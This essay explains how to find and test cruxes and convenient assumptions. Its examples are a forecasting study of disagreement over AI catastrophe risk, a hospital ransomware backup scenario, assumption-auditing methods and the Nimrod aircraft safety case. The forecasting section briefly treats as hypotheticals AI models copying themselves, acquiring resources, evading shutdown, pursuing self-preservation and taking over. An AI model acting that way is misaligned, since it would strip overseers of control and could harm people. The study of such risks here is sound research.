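
The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair for this question were "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", who was concerned.

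| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 1.135 |
| After a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 1.603 |
| After a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.923 |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds (0.176 and 0.460) is 0.285, which is a probability of about 22%. The disagreement would be 1.603 after a "yes" and 0.923 after a "no", so the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923 = 1.074, about 5.35% less than the initial 1.135. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a narrowing of the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points.

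That last figure amounts to a 5.35% reduction in the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points. Either way, the reduction is small and depends on the compromise over P(c). If Yael is right that a "yes" has a 31.5% chance, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters can't expect their own estimates to fall. If Blake's 15% is right, it narrows to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes mainly from assuming that Yael overestimates the chance of a dangerous finding.

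A "yes" would widen the gap between them, because it would worry both of them more but Yael much more. Most of the convergence comes from a "no", because concerned people would worry a little less after seeing several years of progress without these abilities. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

### Questions that divide people further

The most divergent question was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. "Riley", who was concerned, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. A "yes" would lower that to 15%, and a "no" would raise it to about 34%. "Claire", a sceptic, put the chance at one in a billion and wouldn't change it either way. Since both thought a "no" more likely, they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10% once they know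 the answer.

This was also the 2030 question with the highest VOI for the concerned group, at 2.4% of the maximum for the median participant. The sceptics' best question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would give at least a 5% chance of extinction by 2030. Each group expected to learn most from its own peers changing their minds. Concerned people would also learn something from a change among superforecasters, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change among alignment researchers.

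People may defer to their peers for social reasons, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change in their peers' views as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but such a change is less helpful as a crux because it doesn't identify the evidence. A group whose members all wait for one another could also be slow to respond to that evidence.

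How people interpret an answer can matter as much as which answer they expect. One longer-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as evidence that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as evidence that people could control powerful AI. The question had the highest VOI for the concerned group, but it was a divergent crux, so proving that explosive growth was coming would not settle the argument about risk.

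Several popular topics were weak cruxes. Six questions had no value of information at all for the median person in either group:

- whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI systems would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by themselves
- whether AI would become much more of a priority for one US party's supporters than for the other's
- whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems
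- whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation because they help with almost any other goal
- whether at least 40% of a panel from fields such as evolutionary biology would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue such goals

The last two results are surprising, because both groups thought this tendency mattered to the risk, and the related METR question was a good crux. The wording may explain them. One participant said that examples of such behaviour would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them. An analyst who finds that a question has no effect should try a better version before concluding that the underlying issue is unimportant.

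### Disagreements about the longer term

The third explanation did better. The two groups agreed more about the distant future than their estimates of the risk of catastrophe suggest, but they differed greatly about timing.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI exceed people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
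| Will AI cause the deaths of over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad by 2100? | 7.6% | 35% |
| Will it do any of these within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI displace people as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few per cent of tasks could be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars, and an AI would need much better robots to take control of physical resources. People might also build powerful AI without deploying it widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%.

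The fourth explanation is that the groups started from different general beliefs. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned people gave such arguments more weight, and reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. This difference in starting beliefs won't be resolved by 2030. Koçak and colleagues used language models to map the arguments of podcast guests, and also concluded that disagreements about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morality. The agreement between two such different methods is some evidence for this conclusion.

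### How far the results apply

The study had few participants, chosen because they disagreed, so their medians don't estimate what experts in general believe. Each person belongs to 11 of the 121 pairs, so one unusual forecaster can affect many of the results, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that they can't reliably rank most of the questions. The study also had no comparison group that made forecasts without debating, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from that of two months of AI news. It does show that able and willing people can spend dozens of hours in moderated argument and still hold about the same views.

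The definition of catastrophe is a more serious limit. The study counted only human extinction caused by AI, or an AI-caused collapse that kept annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that was permanent but left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count. Many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe, and Carlsmith's argument includes it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe, as defined, to a takeover.

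A broader definition might have changed which questions were cruxes. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone, so they would have learned a lot from progress in lethal technologies. That progress would matter less to estimates of how likely AI is to take over without killing everyone. With the wider set of bad outcomes in the table, the disagreement between the final medians falls by about half on the D measure, though the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to 27. But that set doesn't include a takeover that leaves people numerous and reasonably content, so we can't tell from the study how far apart the groups are on that outcome.

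The 2030 deadline also made small effects likely. It left 70 years in which the risk could still change, and people who put the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect their estimate to rise much. The participants considered questions one at a time, so the study doesn't show how far several surprises together would have moved them. They may also have pictured different events behind the same "yes". When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned person might imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine one that barely meets the criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised the related problem that one criterion would be much harder for a leading model to meet than those listed with it. The results are good evidence that none of these questions would have settled the dispute for these people, but much weaker evidence that nothing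 observable by 2030 could.

### When people divide the problem differently

The search for a shared crux assumes that both people's reasoning contains some of the same claims. Hickman, one of the study's researchers, points out that people may break a problem into different parts and so share no crux question. If one person's map has a single box for institutional competence and the other's has a box for each crisis, a question about one crisis could be a crux for the second person but only a small piece of evidence for the first.

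The study's lists look much like this. Apart from the questions about peers, none of one group's top five questions appeared in the other's top five. The concerned group's questions mostly dealt with alignment, and the sceptics' mostly with lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Two people in this position can exchange single cruxes instead of looking for a double crux. Each would learn what evidence would change the other's mind and could look for it, even if it wouldn't change their own.

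Software can suggest candidate cruxes before the two people meet. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a language model to break a forecasting question into four to eight sub-questions and pick out those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. The model must write each one as a neutral factual question with two contradictory answers. Starting a list this way takes little effort, but it gives both people the same breakdown of the problem, even though one of them might never have divided it that way. The manager and the tester should therefore write down their own reasons before they read the model's questions.

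## Testing whether a crux is a convenient assumption

The network manager's case against the second site depends on the belief that someone with only an ordinary administrator's account can't get into the backups. If the manager is right, step C has a probability of about 0.05 and the chance of a long halt is 0.6%. But the technician hasn't tried the password yet, so the only evidence is the manager's word. Suppose the manager also chose the backup system and wants the money for other things. Then the manager might be just as confident if the belief were false, though this doesn't show that it is.

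The negation test shows how much depends on the belief, but not why the manager holds it. The reason need not be self-interest. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) describes four kinds of influence on an analyst's choice of assumption. They are practical (such as a deadline that forces a simplification), epistemic (a preference for a certain approach), disciplinary (the analyst's training) and socio-political (political views or interests). An analyst with nothing to gain might still treat the backups as safe because there was no time to check, and the estimate would be wrong by just as much.

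### How a convenient assumption passes for something else

A conclusion may depend on a simplification that sounds harmless. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the safety analysis for Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to bury radioactive waste. The modellers treated the rock as uniform and assumed that water seeped through it at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year, so it would take a very long time to reach the waste. Then investigators found a form of chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store. Water must have carried it down within decades, and the estimate rose to about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the original range. The real rock had cracks, which the modellers had left out. Varying the seepage rate within the original range would not have exposed this mistake.

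People also declare cruxes that wouldn't change their minds. A manager who really objects to the cost might cite the password instead, because it is a respectable technical reason to oppose the site. If the technician then opened the backups with an ordinary account, the manager would find another reason, perhaps that the seller is unreliable, and the directors would have spent their time on a question that didn't settle the disagreement.

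A crux that no observation could settle protects its holder even more. Suppose the manager says the staff would notice an intruder in time. If they miss one in a drill, the manager can reply that they would be more alert in a real attack. Saltelli and colleagues cite the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who argues that a prediction is useful for testing a theory only if it could refute the theory. She also points out that when a complicated model makes a wrong prediction, there is no simple way to tell which part is at fault. A modeller can therefore blame whichever part matters least. Some cruxes that people hold honestly are also impossible to settle for now, including much of the disagreement about AI in 2100. It is more suspicious when someone could state a testable version but keeps the vague one.

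Analysts may also adopt an assumption because it makes the data or method they already have seem relevant. The hospital's technicians have a long record of restoring single files, and it would be convenient to assume that this record shows how fast they could rebuild everything. Saltelli and colleagues use the Dutch term "lampposting" for the related habit of studying the uncertainties that are easiest to study. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the garden but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Some methods practically force analysts to invent data, because they require figures that nobody can know. Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist John Kay's complaint that a British scheme for assessing transport projects requires figures such as average car occupancy at different times of day in 2035.

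### Three meanings of "we assume"

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three kinds of assumption that economists tend to confuse. A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor has a negligible effect on what they are studying. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies, such as only where that factor is absent. A heuristic assumption simplifies the reasoning while economists develop the theory, and they can drop it later. The hospital's analysts could mean any of these when they write "we assume that an ordinary account can't open the backups".

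| Kind of assumption | What the analysts mean | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Intruders so rarely get in this way that including it would hardly change the 0.6% | Evidence that it is rare |
| Domain | The 0.6% applies only to hospitals whose backups need a separate password | Evidence that this is such a hospital |
| Heuristic | We are ignoring this possibility for now to keep the first calculation simple | A later calculation that includes it |

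The same sentence can change meaning without anyone rewriting it. In the first draft, the analysts ignore the ordinary account to get the arithmetic started, which is a reasonable heuristic. They don't return to it before the deadline. The directors then read 0.6% as the hospital's risk, which would be correct only if the omission were negligible. When the tester objects, the analysts reply that their figure was only ever for hospitals with a separate password. This is true, but it makes the figure useless to the directors, who don't know whether theirs is such a hospital. No one produces the evidence listed in the table's last column at any stage.

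Musgrave was answering the economist Milton Friedman, who had dismissed complaints about unrealistic assumptions by saying "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave thinks Friedman believed this because he didn't separate the three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption can be literally false and do no harm, as when someone ignores air resistance on a falling brick. But if a domain assumption is unrealistic, the theory applies to very little, which makes it less significant.

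### Chameleon models

A model like this can become a chameleon, which is Pfleiderer's (2020) term in *Chameleons* for a model whose assumptions have doubtful connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply there without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes the account of how one develops. It begins as a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem related to the real world and whose assumptions aren't unrealistic enough to dismiss out of hand. People then start to use the conclusion. If a critic attacks the assumptions, defenders may reply that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions, or that all models deserve equal standing until conclusively tested. Pfleiderer rejects both replies, which together let people treat the model as a description of the world when they want to use it and as a thought experiment when someone challenges it.

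A Dutch study of power lines shows how easily a conclusion can be repeated without the assumption it depends on. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The ministry asked a public health institute how large the risk would be if the lines were causing the disease. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of a national total of 110. This estimate answers the ministry's question, but it assumes that the lines cause leukaemia, and writing that "power lines cause half a case of leukaemia a year" presents that assumption as a finding.

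Pfleiderer also writes of "theoretical cherry picking", which means choosing assumptions for the result they give, much as a dishonest researcher might choose data. Anyone who wants to turn the hospital's original 6% into 0.6% can easily do so by dividing the probability of any one of the four steps by ten. They could put the chance of an attack at 0.05, of getting into the network at 0.04, or of reaching the backups at 0.05. The backups figure is the best one to change because nobody has any records to check it against. Someone selling second sites could instead raise step C to 0.9.

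Larger models give even more freedom. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning from 1981 that "judicious fiddling" can get almost any behaviour out of a complex simulation, often with plausible-looking parameters. They compare this to a program in a Douglas Adams novel whose user specifies the decision first and supplies the facts afterwards. The program then constructs logical-sounding steps from the facts to the decision.

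### Substituting the least favourable value

The quickest test is to set the assumption to its worst plausible value for the conclusion. For step C that is 0.9, which raises the chance of a long halt to 10.8%, so the hospital should buy. No other step can overturn the manager's conclusion while C stays at 0.05.

The same test works on arguments without numbers, where it is called the "least convenient possible world". Suppose someone won't give to a charity abroad because corrupt officials might steal the money. The test is to ask what they would do if they knew this charity lost nothing to corruption. If they still wouldn't give, corruption was at most part of their reason. If they would, they can look for such a charity.

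The directors could ask the manager to imagine that the ordinary password does open the backups. If the manager replies that the staff would still notice an intruder, the directors should add that the attack comes at night and nobody notices. Eventually the manager will either accept the site or give an objection that has nothing to do with security, such as its cost. That objection may be good, but the directors should hear it before they pay anyone to study passwords.

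The test only works if the imagined world is plausible. No defence would survive an intruder who had also bribed every technician, so we learn nothing about the defence being tested if it fails against that intruder.

### Writing down the consequences beforehand

It is easy to say that evidence would change your mind and then find fault with the evidence. The manager can make this harder by writing down, before the technician starts, what each result would mean:

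- If an ordinary account can't open the backups, C stays at 0.05 and the chance of a long halt is 0.6%.
- If an ordinary account can read the backups but not delete them, C rises to 0.3 and the chance is 3.6%.
- If an ordinary account can delete them, C rises to 0.9 and the chance is 10.8%.

Only the last result would lead the hospital to buy the site. If the manager can't write such a list, or writes the same decision beside every result, the password is not the manager's crux.

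Suppose the manager writes beside the last result, "I would have the setting corrected and still not buy the site." This is sensible and may well be the best plan, but it changes the crux. The case against the site would then depend on whether the hospital can correct the setting quickly and keep it correct after a change of supplier. The manager first claimed that the backups are safe now, so the new claim that they will be safe needs its own evidence.

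### Counting which way the assumptions lean

A single favourable assumption may be an accident, but when every doubtful choice in an analysis favours the same conclusion, the reader should look for a reason. Small choices can have a large combined effect. If the analysts lowered the probability of each of the four original steps by a fifth, to 0.4, 0.32, 0.4 and 0.48, none of the figures would look strange, but the chance of a long halt would fall from 6% to 2.5%.

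Four of the hospital's five unstated assumptions, such as the assumption of at most one attack a year, lowered the estimate. Only the fifth, that a second site would survive the attack, favoured buying. If each of the four had been equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, independently of the others, the chance that all four would lower it would be one in sixteen.

But they were more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it, because leaving out a route to harm always lowers it. An honest analyst in a hurry would produce much the same list, so the count is better evidence that 6% is too low than that anyone wanted it to be low.

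The direction in which each assumption pushes the conclusion also matters. With C at 0.05, the chance of a long halt stays below 1.5% even if the manager accepts the highest plausible values for steps A, B and D. Those three values make the manager's case harder, so they aren't convenient assumptions. The directors can focus on C, the only value that helps the manager.

### Asking whether an opponent would accept it

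The outside tester accepts the hospital's figures for steps A, B and D but rejects 0.05 for step C. That is a strong hint that step C is the one to examine, because the tester wants the hospital to buy the site and has no reason to be generous about the other steps. An argument is most persuasive when people on the other side would have accepted its premises before seeing the conclusion.

When modellers ask outsiders about their assumptions, the outsiders may reject the model. Saltelli and colleagues describe an analysis of what a large nuclear accident would cost society. Researchers listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions and showed them to people with a stake in the question, many of whom judged the assumptions implausible or contentious and rejected the model as a guide to policy.

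An opponent's refusal can be convenient too. Saltelli and colleagues cite accounts of tobacco companies exaggerating doubts about the harm from smoking, and of American industry doing the same to prevent stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. The tester might earn a commission on second sites, so the directors should ask for the reason behind a refusal. They can check a reason like "I opened the backups at two similar hospitals with an ordinary account", but not one as general as "passwords are never safe". They should also ask a security engineer with no stake in the purchase.

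### Scoring the support for an assumption

Kloprogge and colleagues offer a more formal test, also published in 2011 as the journal article *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*. Participants list the assumptions in a calculation, pick out those that seem to affect the result most, and score each one from 0 to 2 on six criteria. Kloprogge and colleagues call these scores a "pedigree" because they cover where an assumption came from as well as whether it is plausible. Participants also score the assumption's influence on the result. A low score on any of these, including influence, is a warning.

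The table applies the method to the manager's belief and, for comparison, to the analysts' estimate of recovery time, which comes from other hospitals' records. The scores are invented.

| Criterion | A score of 2 means | A score of 0 means | "The backups are safe" | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of time, money or data | They hardly affected the choice | Without them, the analyst would have assumed something totally different | 1 | 2 |
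| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative | 1 | 2 |
| Alternatives available | Hardly any | Plenty | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Few would | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Few would | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Sensitive | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **0.67** | **1.83** |
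| Influence on the result | Only local | Largely determines the final result | 0 | 1 |

Participants then plot the average against the influence score. The belief about the backups falls in what Kloprogge and colleagues call the "danger zone", where an assumption has weak support and a strong influence. They recommend at least a sensitivity analysis for such assumptions. Analysts can also replace the assumption or run the calculation with several alternatives. In any case, they should tell readers which assumptions the result depends on.

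Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on two figures in a Dutch environmental forecast: the change in the length of the growing season, and deaths and emergency hospital admissions from ozone. Experts listed 23 assumptions for the growing season and 24 for ozone. The weak links for ozone included the assumption that its global background level would stay constant. Those for the growing season included the assumption that the figure was relevant to the forecast at all, which no refinement of the calculation would have tested. PBL's *Goals and use*, part of the Dutch environmental agency's guidance on uncertainty, explains that many assumptions arise where one model's output doesn't fit the next model's input.

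A later review of the power-line study used a similar approach. The reviewers found 35 assumptions, and those with the most influence on the result also tended to have the weakest support. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia was at the top of the list. The most troublesome assumptions were already in the numbers that the institute took from other disciplines before it did any calculations.

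The scores have several weaknesses. Kloprogge and colleagues say that nobody can measure how far an analyst's values shaped an assumption, so the method measures only how much room there was for that influence. The results also varied with who took part and how the group worked. Three experts missed the ozone session, which left the group short of expertise on parts of the calculation. Scores agreed more closely when participants discussed each criterion first, but that might reflect pressure to agree. Many participants found it hard to say what stakeholders would assume, because it depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Averaging can also hide the most relevant score. An assumption that got 0 for sensitivity to the analyst's interests and 2 for everything else would average 1.67 and appear sound.

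### Auditing the whole calculation

Saltelli and colleagues want a similar scrutiny of the entire process by which a model comes to influence policy, which they call sensitivity auditing. They give seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using the mathematics to impress or confuse people.
2. Hunt for assumptions.
3. Look for inputs whose uncertainty someone has played down to make the result look more certain.
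4. Find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does.
5. Aim for transparency.
6. Do the right sums, rather than merely doing the sums right.
7. Focus on the main question and vary all the assumptions together.

The third rule is the most useful for testing the manager's belief. An honest range for step C gives answers on both sides of the hospital's threshold, so writing 0.05 without a range produces a usable answer only by hiding the uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer's standard that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The manager's conclusion can't meet both conditions until somebody tries the password.

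The sixth rule covers mistakes that would not show up in any score. The hospital could calculate the exact chance of losing its backups and still misjudge the risk that care stops, because care can also stop when the backups survive. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate their rules with examples of bad modelling but don't report a trial in which auditing improved a decision.

### Checking for suspicious convergence

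In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

It would be surprising if the same option were best for both aims, even if the aims were related. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner is rarely the best thrower. At the highest level, training for one detracts from the other. There are also many other good runners, and one of them will probably throw better than the best runner. If ten options had unrelated scores for the arts and for welfare, there would be a one in ten chance that the same option came top in both. That chance would be higher if the scores were correlated or there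 were fewer options.

The hospital's manager thinks that leaving the backups alone is the cheapest option, the least work for the staff and also the safest. The last claim deserves suspicion. It would be much less surprising if the backups were safe enough and the money would do more good elsewhere. But if the directors are only choosing between buying and not buying, it isn't very surprising that the cheapest and easiest option is also the safer one, since one of the two has to be safer.

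The manager's history may be more revealing. Lewis recommends looking for beliefs that don't change when a closely related belief does. Suppose that last year the manager opposed the site because criminals rarely attacked hospitals. Attacks have since become common, and the manager still opposes it, but now because the backups are safe. Lewis also describes motivated stopping, in which people examine an argument only until it supports what they already wanted. The manager would be doing this if they read the supplier's security brochure and then saw no need to try the password.

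An innocent explanation is that the manager knows the backups better than anyone else. Lewis suggests checking whether insiders do better than outsiders on related questions with checkable answers. The directors could ask the manager and the tester to predict how many former employees still have working accounts, and then count them. If the manager's prediction is much closer, the manager's word about the backups deserves more weight.

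### When a simplification is justified

An assumption can fail several of these tests and still be true. Lewis warns that it is a fallacy to reject a claim because its supporter is biased, although it is reasonable to give that person's word less weight. Suppose the directors think the backups are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the manager would call them safe with probability 0.95 if they were and 0.8 if they weren't. Hearing the manager call them safe should then raise the directors' estimate from 50% to only about 54%. If an impartial technician would call them safe with probabilities 0.95 and 0.1, the same statement from the technician should raise it to about 90%. The manager's interest makes the statement weak evidence that the backups are safe, but not evidence that they are unsafe. Lewis also points out that the manager can easily find a bias to accuse the tester of, so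 accusing the manager of bias might not help much.

Every model also leaves things out. The hospital's table ignores the attackers' nationality and the weather, and including them would make it worse. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014) suggests that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. A rough estimate of 0.05 would be good enough for deciding whether to hold a staff meeting about ransomware, but not for turning down a site that might keep patients alive.

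Testing every assumption has drawbacks too. In 2006 the US government proposed stricter standards for the risk assessments that its agencies use to justify regulation. Saltelli and colleagues recount that critics saw the proposal as an attempt to slow regulators down in the name of transparency. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can ask for a test of one more assumption, so the directors should limit such requests to assumptions that could change their decision.

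When nobody can test an assumption directly, analysts can build several models that simplify in different ways and see whether they agree. The biologist Richard Levins defended this method, called robustness analysis, in 1966. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes his summary: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If models with different false assumptions all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions.

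Orzack and Sober attacked this idea in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). According to Bycroft, they concluded that it lacks a proper definition. According to *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they also objected that it tries to confirm a claim without observing anything and works only in unusual circumstances. If we knew that at least one of the models was true, any result they all shared would also be true. But usually we know that all of them are false in some way, and they may share the same mistake. *Robustness Analysis* replies that a result can still gain some support once we know which structure the models share and how it produces that result. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* also defends the method as something close to confirmation in evolutionary genetics.

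The hospital's case supports a modest version of Levins's view. The manager could offer three models: the four-step table, a version with two attacks in any year the hospital is attacked, and a version in which an attack is certain. With C at 0.05, they give 0.6%, 1.2% and 1.2%. Their agreement shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on how often criminals attack, but it doesn't support the belief about the backups, because all three models include that belief.

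For a better comparison, the analysts could ignore the backups and find what share of similar hospitals lost more than a week of patient care to ransomware last year. This assumes that the hospital resembles the others, but it doesn't depend on the password working. If the share was also about 0.6%, the directors would have a good reason to believe the manager. If it was 6%, the manager would have to explain why this hospital is ten times safer than the rest, and so far the only explanation relies on a password nobody has tried.

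## Three cases in which a key assumption was convenient or was said to be

The hospital could settle its argument about the password in an afternoon, but other assumptions are harder to test, and some last for decades. An inquiry found one behind the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire, killing everyone on board. Computer scientists found another in their own research on fooling image classifiers. Forecasters still disagree about a third, in a model of how soon AI could do very long tasks. In each case we can ask what people assumed, what depended on it, why it suited them and how it was found.

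### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF), was on a mission over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the Nimrod exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that was at about 400 degrees.

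The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to look into the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Much of his criticism concerns the aircraft's safety case, which should have identified anything that could destroy a Nimrod and shown that somebody had dealt with it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

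The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That phrase comes from the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) added that people also assumed that the system for managing safety must work because it was so complex, and that the MOD could relax once it had hired the original manufacturer to write the safety case.

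Almost everything else depended on the belief that the aircraft was safe. If it was, an unfinished hazard assessment was only a paperwork problem. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Since one hazard could have both labels, between 40% and 70% had at least one. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire started by the hot duct, had both. The MOD's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, notes that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the combustion chamber.

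Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but less than it sounds. A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting through 30 years without one, and then an 18% chance of a fatal fire in the next ten. With a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of getting through 30 years is only about 4%, so a clean record is strong evidence against a risk that high but weak evidence against a risk of 2%.

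Part of the Nimrod's safety record also came from different conditions. The manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s, when the aircraft were nearly 30 years old. In Musgrave's terms for economic theories, "safe" was at best a domain assumption that held for younger aircraft doing easier work. Even the early record included fuel leaks, in the 1970s and 1980s, which caused no alarm. An analyst who counted each leak as a near miss would have found the 30-year record much less reassuring.

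### Why the Nimrod assumption suited people

Finding that the Nimrod was dangerous would have been expensive. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the part of the MOD that supported equipment in service had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer recalled that in earlier days "you had to be on top of airworthiness", but by 2004 an ambitious officer had to be on top of the budget. The replacement aircraft was also late, so the RAF had to keep the old ones flying longer than planned, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for them.

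In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet's airworthiness warned of low staffing, declining experience and the strain of keeping old aircraft flying on shrinking resources. In the notes of a meeting two months later, these concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Nobody required substantive evidence for the belief that the Nimrod was safe. People often test unwelcome claims strictly and accept welcome ones untested, and an outsider can look for this pattern without knowing anyone's motives.

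The contractors had their own reasons not to question the assumption. A thorough safety case would have exposed design flaws that BAE's predecessors had introduced at three stages. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had the most to lose if the assumption was false. They played no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

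Haddon-Cave put the fundamental problems down to structure, culture and procedure, and rejected a coroner's remark that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety". His account of the MOD is largely about overstretched people with savings to deliver, who saw no particular reason to doubt an aircraft that kept coming home. People in that position can adopt a convenient assumption without concealing a danger they know about.

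Only the loss of XV230 exposed the assumption, though an earlier incident could have done so with much less harm. In November 2004 one of the ducts ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was not finished until four months later.

### The inquiry's evidence and its remedies

The physical evidence was poor because enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, but the coroner reached a different view of its source. The disagreement hardly matters for the safety case, because every source that Haddon-Cave considered viable leads to hazard H73, in which fuel meets the same hot duct.

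His claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is less certain, because it depends on how people would have responded to a warning, and the MOD had neglected warnings before. He also names other causes, including the delay in replacing the aircraft. Had the replacement arrived on time, XV230 would probably have left service already. Still, the safety case was meant to assess H73, and that assessment was left unfinished even though the hazard had already been listed and numbered.

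Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of starting from the assumption of safety. He wanted the documents to be shorter and written in-house instead of by industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also endorsed a suggestion from engineers at the University of York that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". The first claim leads readers to ask which risks are controlled, and how. The problem was not limited to one aircraft. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

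In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (*Nimrod Review*, 2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was among the four it rejected, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (UK MAA, 2014), a presentation by the regulator that the government set up in response. Rejecting the name probably did little harm, because an organisation can still assume safety in a document called a risk case. Bringing the work in-house would not obviously help either, because the MOD's own team rated H73 tolerable while under pressure to save money. An independent regulator does more to address the motive, since it doesn't have to find the savings.

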